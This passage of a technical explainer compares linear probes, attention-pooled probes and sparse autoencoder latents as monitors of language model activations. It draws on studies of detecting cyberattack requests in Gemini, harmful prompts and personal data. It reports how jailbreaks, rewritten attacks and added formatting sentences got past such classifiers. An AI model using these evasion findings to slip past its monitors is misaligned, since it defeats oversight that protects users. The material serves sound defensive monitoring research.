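This is the length of δ′ times the cosine of the angle between u and δ′, so it is largest when the two point the same way. Because rescaling makes the noise white, the optimal u is a plain matched filter. Setting Σ^(½)w = Σ^(−½)δ converts this filter back to the original space and gives w = Σ⁻¹δ. Under these assumptions, no curved boundary can do better, because the logarithm of the ratio between the two classes' densities is a linear function of h with the same w.

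For example, the activations might have two entries with independent noise of variances 1 and 9, and class means that differ by δ = (2, 6).

| | Difference of means | Whitened detector |
|---|---|---|
| Direction w | (2, 6) | (2/1, 6/9) = (2, 0.67) |
| Difference between average scores | 2×2 + 6×6 = 40 | 2×2 + 0.67×6 = 8 |
| Variance of the scores | 4×1 + 36×9 = 328 | 4×1 + 0.44×9 = 8 |
| Separation d | 40/√328 = 2.21 | 8/√8 = 2.83 |
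| TPR at 5% FPR | 71% | 88% |

The last row uses z = 1.645, the value that 5% of a standard normal distribution exceeds. The two entries are equally informative, since each separates the classes by two of its own standard deviations. The difference of means gives the second entry three times the weight of the first because the second has a larger raw difference, and so passes through most of that entry's noise. The whitened detector detects 17 percentage points more of the positives from the same activations.

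Σ is hard to estimate. An activation with 4,000 entries has about 8 million distinct variances and covariances, and with only 400 examples the estimated matrix has no inverse. The usual fix is to add a constant λ to every variance before inverting. A larger λ makes the probe rely less on the estimated matrix, and a very large one brings it back to the difference of means. Because the noise is much the same for every detector in a bank, the retailer can estimate one covariance matrix from thousands of unlabelled replies and reuse it. Each new detector then needs only its own two averages.

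Logistic regression avoids estimating the covariance Σ and doesn't require Gaussian classes. If the classes are Gaussian with equal covariance, it converges to the whitened direction as the number of examples grows. With fewer examples than dimensions, it can usually separate the training set perfectly, and the weights then grow without limit unless the loss includes a penalty on their size.

Switching between these methods doesn't help if a single direction can't capture the feature, as with features that fill several dimensions. A common nonlinear alternative is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that transforms each activation before scoring it. An MLP can learn curved boundaries but has more parameters to fit.

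### The Gemini study

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tests many of these choices together. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The task is hard because legitimate security work uses the same vocabulary. They trained probes on 3,175 examples, almost all of them short, and tested them under several kinds of distribution shift:

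- **Long prompts.** These averaged over 900,000 tokens for the harmless examples. For the attacks, the researchers inserted a harmful request before, after or among large amounts of code. They excluded 1,711 of 2,147 long attacks from the clean evaluation because the same requests appeared in the short training data.
- **Conversations.** An attack begins innocently and becomes explicit over several turns. Matching harmless conversations discuss security but never become malicious.
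- **Jailbreaks.** These apply known tricks for getting past a model's safety training, such as adding a special suffix to a harmful request.
- **Rewritten attacks.** Gemini 2.5 Pro turned each request into a story that contains it.

The researchers trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. They introduced two new ways of pooling, both of which first pass each activation through a small MLP and use several "heads", each with its own scoring direction. A MultiMax probe adds up each head's highest score in the text. A rolling attention probe calculates an attention-weighted average in every window of ten tokens and takes the highest one. The researchers also ran AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score well. After about 2,500 candidate designs, this search also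 arrived at taking maxima over tokens.

The table gives error rates in per cent. The first two columns are false positive rates on ordinary traffic, and the next five are the shares of attacks missed.

| Classifier | False alarms, short | False alarms, long | Missed, short | Missed, long | Missed, conversations | Missed, jailbreaks | Missed, rewritten | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
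| Linear, mean | 1.1 | 0.5 | 14 | 99 | 63 | 70 | 48 | 6.18 |
| Linear, moving average | 1.0 | 13.6 | 11 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 14 | 8.63 |
| Attention | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10 | 88 | 36 | 2 | 43 | 3.53 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 1.2 | 9 | 1 | 29 | 3 | 36 | 2.38 |
| MultiMax | 0.3 | 7.8 | 15 | 0 | 31 | 5 | 45 | 5.35 |
| Rolling attention | 0.7 | 1.2 | 9 | 3 | 26 | 2 | 42 | 2.64 |
| AlphaEvolve's design | 0.1 | 1.7 | 10 | 5 | 32 | 11 | 28 | 2.53 |
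| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3 | 0.7 | 9 | 6 | 14 | 9 | 21 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2 | 0.2 | 16 | 13 | 21 | 11 | 34 | 2.21 |

The long prompts show the dilution effect from the earlier example. The mean-pooled probe missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of long ones, and attention pooling only reduced the miss rate on long attacks to 88%. The moving-average probe, whose direction is fitted in the same way as the mean-pooled probe's, differs only in its pooling. It missed 2% of long attacks, but it raised false alarms on 14% of long harmless prompts and 75% of harmless conversations about security. Rolling attention kept both misses and false alarms low on long prompts without any long training examples. Training the ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked about as well, but it took 22 times the resources to train.

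The comparison is somewhat unfair to linear probes. On the public datasets, the researchers' own linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.944 for ordinary logistic regression. They attribute the gap to training settings tuned for larger probes. Poor fitting may therefore also explain some of the linear probes' errors on short prompts. AlphaEvolve's result on long prompts is also not fully comparable with the others, because the search used some long prompts to score its candidates.

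The overall error depends heavily on how the researchers weighted each kind of mistake: 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. A plain weighted average of the published rates is higher than the published totals (3.1% for Flash, for instance), and the error bars are wide, so small differences in the last column mean little. According to the text, one variant of the rolling attention probe outperformed all the language models, but in the study's table its error is 2.50%, higher than that of both Flash and Pro. Under an earlier weighting, which gave missed attacks a weight of only 1, the rolling attention probe did beat both, with an error of 0.88% against 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. But at the thresholds this weighting produced, the probe missed 70% of the rewritten attacks, and high miss rates like this led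 the researchers to change the weighting.

The best probes perform nearly as well as a prompted language model and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The choice of design mattered far more than the random starting point for training. Keeping the best of 100 starting points typically lowered the overall error by 0.3 percentage points, while the mean-pooled linear probe's error was nearly 4 points higher than the best design's. The differences among the top designs were not statistically significant.

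The researchers then combined the rolling attention probe with a prompted model, Flash, in a cascade. Very low or very high probe scores are used directly to classify prompts, and those in between go to Flash. The lowest error came from sending about 8% of prompts to Flash (an appendix gives 3%), and a cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash had a lower error than Flash alone. The researchers chose these settings by comparing results on the test data, which slightly favours the cascade, and most of the confidence intervals overlap. The cascade still makes sense when attacks are rare, because most traffic never reaches the more expensive model.

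Google has since used these findings in deploying probes in Gemini. Rewritten attacks remain a serious weakness. The rolling attention probe missed 42% of them, and Flash missed 21%. The study also covers only prompts, while the retailer's probes run on the assistant's replies, so the retailer would have to repeat the comparison on its own logs. These replies are short enough for attention pooling to be a reasonable first choice, but a probe that scores whole conversations should use a sliding window.

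### Probes that spend more computation on hard inputs

A cascade doesn't need a second language model. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, build one inside the probe itself, by starting with a linear probe and adding terms that involve products of the activation's entries. If z is the mean activation of a text, the score is

s = w₀ + w·z + (second-order term) + (third-order term) + …

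The second-order term can respond to two entries being large together, even if neither means much alone. To keep the number of parameters manageable, the term of order k has the form

λ₁(u₁·z)ᵏ + λ₂(u₂·z)ᵏ + … + λ₆₄(u₆₄·z)ᵏ

with its own directions u and weights λ for each k. Computing one such term takes 64 dot products, compared with one for the linear probe.

Training the terms in order makes it possible to stop early. Oldfield and colleagues fit the linear probe first and freeze it, then fit the second-order term to improve its predictions, freeze that too, and continue up to the fifth order. Every partial sum is then a usable classifier. When they trained all the terms together, the partial sums were unreliable.

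After each term, the monitor converts the score into a probability and stops if that probability is close enough to 0 or 1, for example below 10% or above 90%. With those limits, a linear score of 3 corresponds to 95%, so the monitor stops immediately. A score of 0.5 corresponds to 62%, so it computes the second-order term and checks again. With suitable limits, this procedure often matched the full polynomial while using only slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear probe.

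The full polynomial was only slightly better than the linear probe. The table gives results for detecting harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, a dataset with many disguised requests. The F1 score combines the TPR with the share of alarms that are correct, and 100 is perfect.

| Model | Linear probe | MLP | Fifth-order polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.0 | 88.5 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.5 | 85.5 | 85.6 |
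| gpt-oss-20b | 86.7 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.2 | 83.8 | 84.5 |

For Llama, a simpler probe using only products of pairs scored even higher, at 84.8. Oldfield and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 10% for some categories of harm, so the extra terms may help more with some features than these averages suggest. They also note that adding terms doesn't always improve performance.

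Another advantage they claim is that the second-order term shows exactly how much each pair of entries contributed to an alarm. In their example, a request for instructions to build a nuclear bomb scored 18.11 in total, but the most influential pairs they display added only about 0.005 each, so the breakdown hardly explains the alarm to a person.

The linear probes scored 95 to 98 on validation data taken from the training set but 83 to 88 on the test set. This drop of 10 to 12 points is many times larger than any gain from the polynomial, so a retailer with limited time would probably benefit more from collecting varied examples than from adding terms. The polynomial also takes an average over all tokens as its input, and extra terms can't restore a signal that averaging has diluted. If a long conversation contains one request for a card number, the linear probe may return a confident negative,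 and the monitor will then stop early without computing the extra terms.

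## Trained probes or the latents of a sparse autoencoder

Every probe described so far needs labelled examples of its feature. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands of latents without labels, and one of them may respond to requests for payment details. The retailer would have to find that latent, check how closely it matches the definition, and test whether a probe fitted on the same replies does better.

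### Finding the latents for a feature

The quickest method is to search the labels that a language model has written for the latents, but these labels can be wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reports a latent that responds to Italian concepts and classifies the paper's Italy dataset with an AUROC of 0.989. Its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so a search for "Italy" would have missed it.

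With labelled replies, the retailer can rank the latents directly. Kantamneni and colleagues rank them by the difference in average activation strength between positive and negative examples. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) score each latent by its highest activation strength in a text and keep the latent with the best AUROC. A third method starts with a trained probe and finds the latent whose row of U is closest to it in direction. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) did this for 26 probes, one for each letter of the alphabet, which detect words starting with that letter. For every probe, one or two latents stood out clearly.

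An SAE is trained without labels, but someone who uses labelled examples to choose among its thousands of latents can easily pick one that matches an accidental pattern. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUROC of 0.82, although it responds mostly to punctuation. In that dataset, the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end with a full stop and the human texts with a space.

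The compute needed to use a single latent depends on the SAE's design. In the simplest design, a latent needs about as much compute as a linear probe. In a Top-K SAE, only the k latents with the highest scores stay active, so a monitor has to score every latent in the dictionary to know whether a particular one is active.

### Judging a match by precision and recall

Precision is the share of flagged replies that really contain the feature, and recall is another name for the true positive rate. The formula for the F1 score is:

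F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the retailer tests four latents on its 1,050 labelled replies, 50 of which contain a request for payment details. A latent flags a reply if it is active anywhere in the reply.

| Detector | Replies flagged | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: requests for card numbers | 20 | 19 | 95% | 38% | 0.54 |
| B: payment cards | 200 | 46 | 23% | 92% | 0.37 |
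| C: requests for bank details | 16 | 14 | 88% | 28% | 0.42 |
| D: requests for information | 300 | 48 | 16% | 96% | 0.27 |
| A or C | 35 | 32 | 91% | 64% | 0.75 |
| B and D | 60 | 44 | 73% | 88% | 0.80 |

None of the four latents matches the definition. A and C are too narrow, so it helps to raise an alarm when either is active. B and D are too broad, so it helps to require both to be active.

Precision also depends on how common the feature is in the test set. Latent B flags 92% of the payment requests and 15.4% of the other replies. If half the replies in the test set were payment requests, its precision would be 86% instead of 23%.

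Whether an SAE's latents are narrow or broad depends largely on its L0, the average number of latents active per token. In the SAEs that Chanin and colleagues tested, the first-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall when L0 was low, and the reverse when it was high. F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, but no SAE's latents matched the linear probes.

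### How a feature splits

A larger dictionary often divides a feature among several latents, which Chanin and colleagues call feature splitting. In one SAE for the language model Gemma-2-2B, they found a latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L", but no single latent for both.

To detect a split, they fit a classifier on the best latent, then on the best two, and so on. If F1 jumps when the second latent is added, the two probably cover different parts of the feature. This happened for the letter L. Latents A and C in the retailer's table behave the same way, and the remedy is to use both.

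### How a specific latent absorbs a general one

A harder failure to notice is that a latent can look like a detector for a general feature but stay inactive on some cases because a more specific latent activates instead. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, and it results from how SAE training rewards sparsity.

Let p be the direction for "asks for payment details" and c the direction for "asks for the security code". They are perpendicular unit vectors. A reply that asks for a card number has the activation p. A reply that asks for the security code has both features, so its activation is p + c.

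| Reply asks for | Activation | Separate latents: general, specific | Total strength | After absorption: general, specific | Total strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| card number | p | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| security code | p + c | 1, 1 | 2 | 0, 1.41 | 1.41 |

With separate latents, the general one has direction p and the specific one has direction c, and both must be active to rebuild p + c. Training penalizes the total strength of the latents or limits how many are active, so the SAE can improve by changing the specific latent's direction to (p + c)/√2. This latent then rebuilds p + c by itself at a strength of √2 ≈ 1.41.

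The general latent must then be inactive on requests for the security code, or the reconstruction would contain p twice. Its row of U therefore changes from p to p − c. The new row's dot product with p is still 1, but its dot product with p + c is 1 − 1 = 0. The SAE still reconstructs every activation perfectly, and its penalty is lower.

The general latent now misses every request for a security code. But a linear probe along p scores 1 on both replies, because its score is computed directly from the activation, which still contains p.

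Chanin and colleagues tested this on artificial activations with four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made a feature present in 5% of the inputs occur only with one present in 25%. The latent for the more common feature stopped responding whenever the rarer one was present, so it missed a fifth of the inputs containing its feature.

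They also traced an example in Gemma-2-2B. Latent 6510 in one SAE looks like a detector for tokens that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It is inactive on the token "short", where latent 1085 is active instead. Latent 1085's direction has only about a fifth of latent 6510's cosine similarity with the "starts with S" probe, but its activation is about five times as strong, so it contributes a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

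To check that this contribution matters, Chanin and colleagues asked the model for the word's first letter and set latents to zero one at a time. Zeroing latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on the answer, but it had little effect after they took the "starts with S" component out of the latent's direction. The model has the information that "short" starts with S, but anyone who relies on latent 6510 would conclude that the model lacks this information. The researchers found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the size or sparsity didn't eliminate it.

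In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (June 2026), Zhang, Lin and colleagues re-examined absorption in 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and found it less clear-cut. In one SAE, the latent for "s" was inactive on 682 tokens that start with s. On 306 of these, a latent for the fragment "st" was active instead, but that latent also responded to "estanding", which doesn't start with s. In general, about half the tokens on which an absorbing latent was active didn't start with the relevant letter. When absorption was spread over many latents, each one accounted for only about 1% of the missed tokens.

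This makes absorption hard to repair. The retailer could add the security-code latent to its detector with an "or", but there may be dozens of others, and each adds false alarms. Raising L0 reduces the misses. As L0 rose, the chance that the general latent was active alongside a specific one went from 41% to 99%. But the general latents also became broader, which caused more false alarms.

### Fitting a classifier on several latents

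Combining latents by hand works for two or three. For more, the usual method is a k-sparse probe, which is a linear classifier on k chosen latents:

s = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … + vₖzₖ + b

Here z₁ is the activation strength of the first chosen latent and v₁ is its weight. Kantamneni and colleagues choose the k latents whose average activations differ most between the classes, then fit logistic regression with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero. They use 16 latents to keep the classifier readable by a person and 128 for accuracy. Using more latents worked better, as did using SAEs with a higher L0, but dictionary size mattered little.

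The gain in accuracy from a few extra latents can be modest. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports that an SAE for Gemma-2-2B had an average accuracy of 76% with one latent and 80% with five, over 113 classification datasets.

How many latents a feature needs depends partly on geometry, which Zhang and colleagues study. In the simplest SAE design, a latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can match a feature exactly only if some flat boundary separates every example of the feature from everything else. Requiring several latents to be active together defines a region with several flat sides. This region can match a feature exactly if no negative example lies between positive ones (more precisely, inside their convex hull). These results show which matches are possible, but training may not produce the latents needed for them.

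On artificial data, a cluster surrounded by others had an F1 of 0.41 with one latent and 0.89 with seven. The effect was smaller on real data. For one-star reviews, requiring three latents instead of one raised F1 from 0.54 to 0.59. In the simple design, thirteen of the fifteen image and review categories tested did best with several latents. But when Zhang and colleagues also considered Top-K SAEs, a single Top-K latent gave the best score for twelve of the fifteen. A Top-K latent is active only if its score is among the K highest, so its boundary already depends on many other latents. The retailer should therefore compare the designs' final scores, not their gains from combining latents.

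The same study gives a reason to test combinations on fresh text. One rule for a latent that covered words starting with "b" scored an F1 of 0.93 on held-out tokens but 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. The latent also responded to tokens such as "getBean" and "listBox", and seemed to represent roughly "the letter near the start". The risk that a rule fits one sample but fails elsewhere grows when someone searches over combinations. A dictionary of 16,384 latents contains 134 million pairs, so with only 50 payment requests to match, some pairs will fit by chance.

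### Comparisons with trained probes

An early comparison by Anthropic researchers, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, 2024), slightly favoured latents. The researchers trained classifiers to detect harmful prompts about biological weapons, using either raw activations or each latent's highest strength in the prompt. The latents did about as well as raw activations, or slightly better, on data written by a language model, but slightly worse on prompts written by people. The latents' clearest advantage was on prompts translated into other languages and encodings, where the AUROC was 0.96 with latents and 0.90 with raw activations. The researchers still described raw activations as a strong baseline. Three larger studies in 2025 favoured trained probes.

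**AxBench** (Wu et al.) takes 500 concepts from the automatic labels of SAE latents, so each concept has a latent that supposedly detects it. A language model wrote the positive examples. The test data has about 72 texts per concept, including hard negatives that use a related word in another sense. The table gives AUROCs averaged over all concepts and over two layers in each of two Gemma-2 models.

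| Detector | Labelled texts per concept | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 144 | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 144 | 0.940 |
| Prompted language model | none | 0.929 |
| Latent chosen with labelled texts | 144 | 0.917 |
| Word counts | 144 | 0.914 |
| Latent chosen by its automatic label | none | 0.695 |

Most of the gap between the SAE and the probes comes from the automatic labels. Choosing the latent with 144 labelled texts instead closes about nine tenths of the gap, but a probe trained on the same texts is still slightly better. The ranking changed little when only about 1% of the texts were positive.

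Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract meanings. Word counts alone scored 0.914, so much of the test seems to measure vocabulary. The SAEs for the smaller model were also trained on a different version of it from the one tested. These weaknesses make 0.695 a poor estimate of what latents with good labels could do, but they are not a reason to choose latents by label today.

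Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE probes would help someone who already has good alternatives. For each of 113 datasets, they chose the best of several methods on validation data and recorded its test AUROC. They then repeated the procedure with SAE probes among the options. The other methods included logistic regression and a small neural network, and all of them used Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token of each text.

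With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance dropped slightly. The researchers expected latents to help more under difficult conditions, so they varied the number of examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positives from 5% to 95%. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any setting. They also performed worse than logistic regression when up to half the training labels were wrong, and often when the test data differed from the training data.

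In one of their examples, a latent for "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it doesn't respond to the French phrase at all. Bricken and colleagues had found the opposite pattern with translated prompts. Whether a latent carries over to another language evidently depends on the latent, so a retailer with French customers would need to check each one it uses.

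Kantamneni and colleagues also tried to explain the earlier positive result. SAE probes that read only the last token beat the other methods on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each latent's highest strength over all tokens raised this to 19.6% on a sample of 60 datasets, but the other methods still read only the last token. When the researchers gave those methods attention pooling, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent advantage came from pooling.

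**Harmful intent.** Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested detectors for harmful requests to Gemma-2-9B in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (2025). They trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. The two sets used different jailbreaks to disguise harmful requests. Both also included harmless tasks on harmful-looking text, such as counting its words or repeating it in capitals.

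A linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the new sources. The best single latent could not properly separate even the training prompts. A classifier using roughly 5 to 20 latents was almost perfect on prompts like those in training, but it transferred less well to the new ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Part of the problem is information that the SAE discards. When the researchers fitted a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, its performance fell by only 0.002 on test prompts from the original sources but by 0.048 on the new ones. This loss would be easy to miss without data from a different source.

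### What the negative results show

Smith and colleagues had expected a classifier with few latents to ignore accidental patterns and therefore transfer better. They suggest several reasons why it didn't. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of the concepts the model uses. The SAE may lack some of the right latents, or it may have latents for accidental patterns too. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that latents are missing. It reports that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features in artificial data where those features were known.

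In the discussion under the DeepMind post, Sam Marks objected that such experiments do not test how well an SAE separates a model's concepts, because even a perfect SAE might not produce classifiers that transfer better than ordinary probes. He thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the latents to choose which ones to keep. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a small gap between the SAE classifiers and ordinary probes would have been acceptable, but the large one suggests that the SAE failed to find the right concepts. This disagreement matters for judging SAEs as a research tool, but it does not affect the retailer's choice, since the retailer needs the more accurate detector either way.

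*Steering LLMs?* (2026), a reply to AxBench, argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines at steering, which means changing a model's output by altering its activations. Its argument is about steering, so it doesn't affect the comparison of detectors.

Better SAEs could still change the results, but progress is hard to measure. In Chanin's 2026 audit of SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, the most reliable measure was the accuracy of small classifiers on the 113 datasets, but even that did not reliably separate similar SAEs. He trained four variants of one design from three random starting points each. When the classifiers used 16 latents, a different variant scored best for each starting point. Two other measures, TPP and SCR, could get worse during training, and he recommends not using them. A retailer comparing SAEs should therefore test them on its own labelled replies.

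### The Rakuten detector

The main counterexample comes from Rakuten, a Japanese technology company that wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agent. Goodfire, the interpretability company that built the detector with Rakuten, reports in *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) that classifiers on SAE latents worked best among the probes and that Rakuten deployed them.

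The detector runs a separate model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each message and classifies every token. For privacy reasons, Goodfire trained the detector only on invented messages. Goodfire compared classifiers on latents, classifiers on raw activations, attention probes, and a smaller language model fine-tuned for the task. On real messages in English and Japanese, the classifiers on latents had higher recall than the other probes, and their recall dropped less from invented to real data.

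The fine-tuned model did just as well when a detector had to mark each item exactly, and better when marking half the item was enough. Goodfire argues for probes over fine-tuning because one can add a new probe to the same model with little extra compute and without changing the others. This applies to any bank of probes, with or without an SAE.

Two of the account's most striking figures don't compare latents with raw activations either. The first compares a trained classifier with an untrained prompt: the detector's F1 was 96%, against 51% for the same Llama model when prompted to find personal data. The second is Goodfire's estimate that the detector costs between a tenth and a five-hundredth as much as prompted models of similar accuracy. Goodfire notes that probes on raw activations would save as much.

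Goodfire suggests several reasons why its result differs from the earlier ones. The shift from invented to real messages may have been larger. Its SAE had only eight latents per activation dimension, while earlier studies mostly used 32, and a smaller dictionary should split features less. Goodfire also classified tokens instead of whole prompts, and many messages were in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support. On English data alone, the latents had no advantage over raw activations.

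This is a company's account of its own work, on private messages that others can't check. It is still useful evidence, because many retailers would also have to train on invented data and deploy on real messages. It justifies including latents in such a comparison, but not assuming they will perform best.

### Inspecting data and finding unexpected features

Latents have been more useful for finding problems in training data. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents for separating their harmful and harmless prompts responded to question marks, because the harmful prompts were all instructions and only harmless ones were questions. They corrected this and other differences before training the final probes, so the linear probe's excellent result partly depended on the SAE.

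Bricken and colleagues found a latent for academic formatting instructions that their classifier treated as a sign of harmlessness. They added sentences about word counts and italics to 300 harmful prompts, and the classifier then labeled almost all of them harmless. The added sentences worked equally well against the classifier that used raw activations, so latents can reveal weaknesses in a probe that doesn't use them.

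An ordinary trained classifier can also do this without an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues ran one over 2.8 million tokens of general text and read the passages where it scored highest, which also exposed the punctuation problem in the ChatGPT dataset. But latents separate the different patterns a classifier relies on, whereas one probe's highest scores may show only the strongest pattern.

Latents are awkward for exploring long conversations because there are so many activations to read. If 50 latents are active per token, a reply of 500 tokens produces 25,000 latent activations. In June 2026, Der, Kamath and Thompson described a possible solution from the Anthropic Fellows Program in *Circuits Updates*. They average the model's activations over a whole turn by the user or the assistant and train an SAE on the averages. The same reply would then have only 50 active latents.

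In one example, the assistant wrongly says that the highest number below 100 without a 9 is 95. The most active latents of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the most active turn-averaged latent concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model used as a judge chose the turn-averaged latents as the more complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But it could use them to pick the right turn out of ten only 74% of the time, compared with 95% for ordinary latents, which often correspond to specific words.

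The researchers present these results as preliminary. Turn-averaged latents seem suited to classifying a reply as a whole. They are a poor choice for spotting one request for a card number in a long reply, because averaging dilutes the signal from that request, as it does with a mean-pooled probe.

### Choosing a detector

A trained probe is the better default for a feature that the retailer can define and label. This holds even with only a handful of labeled examples, where Kantamneni and colleagues found that latents gave no benefit on average. If the retailer has no labels, it can prompt a language model to label some replies, check a sample by hand, and train a probe on them. Judging by the AxBench figures, this should work much better than trusting a latent's automatic label.

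Latents are the better choice when the retailer doesn't know what to look for. Suppose complaints about the assistant double in a month. The retailer could compare the latents active in the conversations that led to complaints with those active in ordinary conversations, and might find that the assistant has begun promising delivery dates. Once it knows to look for these promises, the retailer can collect examples and train a probe to detect them. It then doesn't have to rely on a latent that may change when someone retrains the SAE.

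The choice is less clear when people need to understand what a detector uses. Bricken and colleagues built small decision trees from latents. One tree checked in turn for latents related to dangerous pathogens, making something airborne, and keeping a pathogen alive. A person can follow such a tree, but it was less accurate than logistic regression. The lower accuracy may be acceptable where explanations matter more than catching every case. Otherwise, the retailer can fit a classifier on latents once to see which patterns its examples contain, correct the data, and then train an ordinary probe on it.

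Marks describes a situation in which latents could do more than that, when something else always accompanies the feature in the available data. If every payment request in the logs occurs at checkout, a probe may learn to detect the checkout instead. Someone who recognizes the checkout latents could exclude them from the classifier without any counterexamples. The retailer can avoid the problem by writing payment requests for other situations, but this is harder for features such as an intention to deceive, because perhaps nobody knows how to write a convincing example.

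## Features that fill more than one dimension

A linear probe reads a single direction, which is usually enough for a feature that is either present or absent. Other features also have a value, such as a day, a colour or an amount, and a model may spread the values over a plane or along a curve. Suppose the retailer wants to know when its assistant names a delivery day. If the model stores the seven days as points around a circle, no single direction points to all seven.

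### What one direction misses

One number is enough to give a position on a circle (the angle) or on a helix, but the circle needs a plane and the helix needs three dimensions. For a detector built from dot products, the number of dimensions in the surrounding flat space matters most.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines when a multi-dimensional feature cannot be split into simpler ones. Latitude and longitude fill a plane but are two separate features if they vary independently. Dog breeds fill many dimensions, but if each token names only one breed, each breed can have its own direction. A feature is irreducible if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it in either of these ways. Days of the week on a circle are irreducible because knowing one coordinate narrows the other to at most two values.

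To see what a probe with a single direction misses, suppose that naming a day adds a vector of length 4 to the activation, and that the vectors for the days lie in a plane, with neighbouring days 51° apart. The activation also contains noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A probe along Monday's vector with a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of replies that name no day, whose activations contain only noise.

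| Day named | Angle from Monday | Average score | Replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 4.00 | 95% |
| Sunday or Tuesday | 51° | 2.49 | 57% |
| Saturday or Wednesday | 103° | −0.89 | under 0.1% |
| Friday or Thursday | 154° | −3.60 | almost none |

If all seven days are equally common, the probe catches 30% of the replies that name a day. Training it on all the days doesn't help. The seven vectors add up to zero, so the average activation is the same with and without a day, and both the difference of means and the whitened direction computed from it are zero. Logistic regression can't find a useful direction either.

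Linear probes may work better on the circles found in real networks than on ideal ones. Engels and colleagues found that the dimension with the most variance usually reflected how strongly the feature was present, and that the circle widened as the feature grew stronger, so the whole shape was more like a cone. Every day then scores high along the cone's axis, and a linear probe may reliably detect that a day is named without being able to tell which one. The retailer should therefore first decide whether it needs to know which day is named or only that one is.

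### Circles for days and months

Engels and colleagues searched for irreducible features by grouping SAE latents with similar directions. They rebuilt activations from one group at a time and looked at the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle. These three groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a measure of irreducibility. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

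To find out whether models use the circles, the researchers gave them questions such as what day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions about days correctly, and 125 of 144 about months. The researchers then fitted a circular probe, which has two directions instead of one. For day number α, its two scores should be

(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

The researchers moved the activation to another day's point on this circle and set everything outside the circle to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation with one from a question about the other day. This is much stronger evidence that the model uses the circle than a round plot is. GPT-2 has the circles too but answered only 8 of the 49 questions about days correctly, so a model can represent a feature without being able to do this arithmetic with it.

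The circle also represents values between the days. In Mistral 7B, "very late on Monday" lies closer to Tuesday than plain "Monday" does, and "very early on Monday" lies closer to Sunday.

Engels and colleagues found few other features of this kind that they could interpret, and did not know whether such features were rare or their method was poor at finding them. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) have since found more in Llama 3.1 8B by writing sentences that varied only one quantity. Ages, temperatures and days lie along smooth curves, and colours form a bowl, with hue running around it. When the researchers moved activations gradually from one value to the next, the model's output also changed gradually. But sentences written to vary one quantity are especially likely to reveal curves, so we can't infer from this result what share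 of a model's features have this shape.

### Measuring the length of the projection

One remedy is to ask how much of the activation lies in the feature's plane, regardless of the angle. Let v₁, …, vₖ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the feature's subspace, and let h be the activation after subtracting the average for text without the feature. The score is the squared length of the projection onto the subspace:

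T = (v₁·h)² + (v₂·h)² + … + (vₖ·h)²

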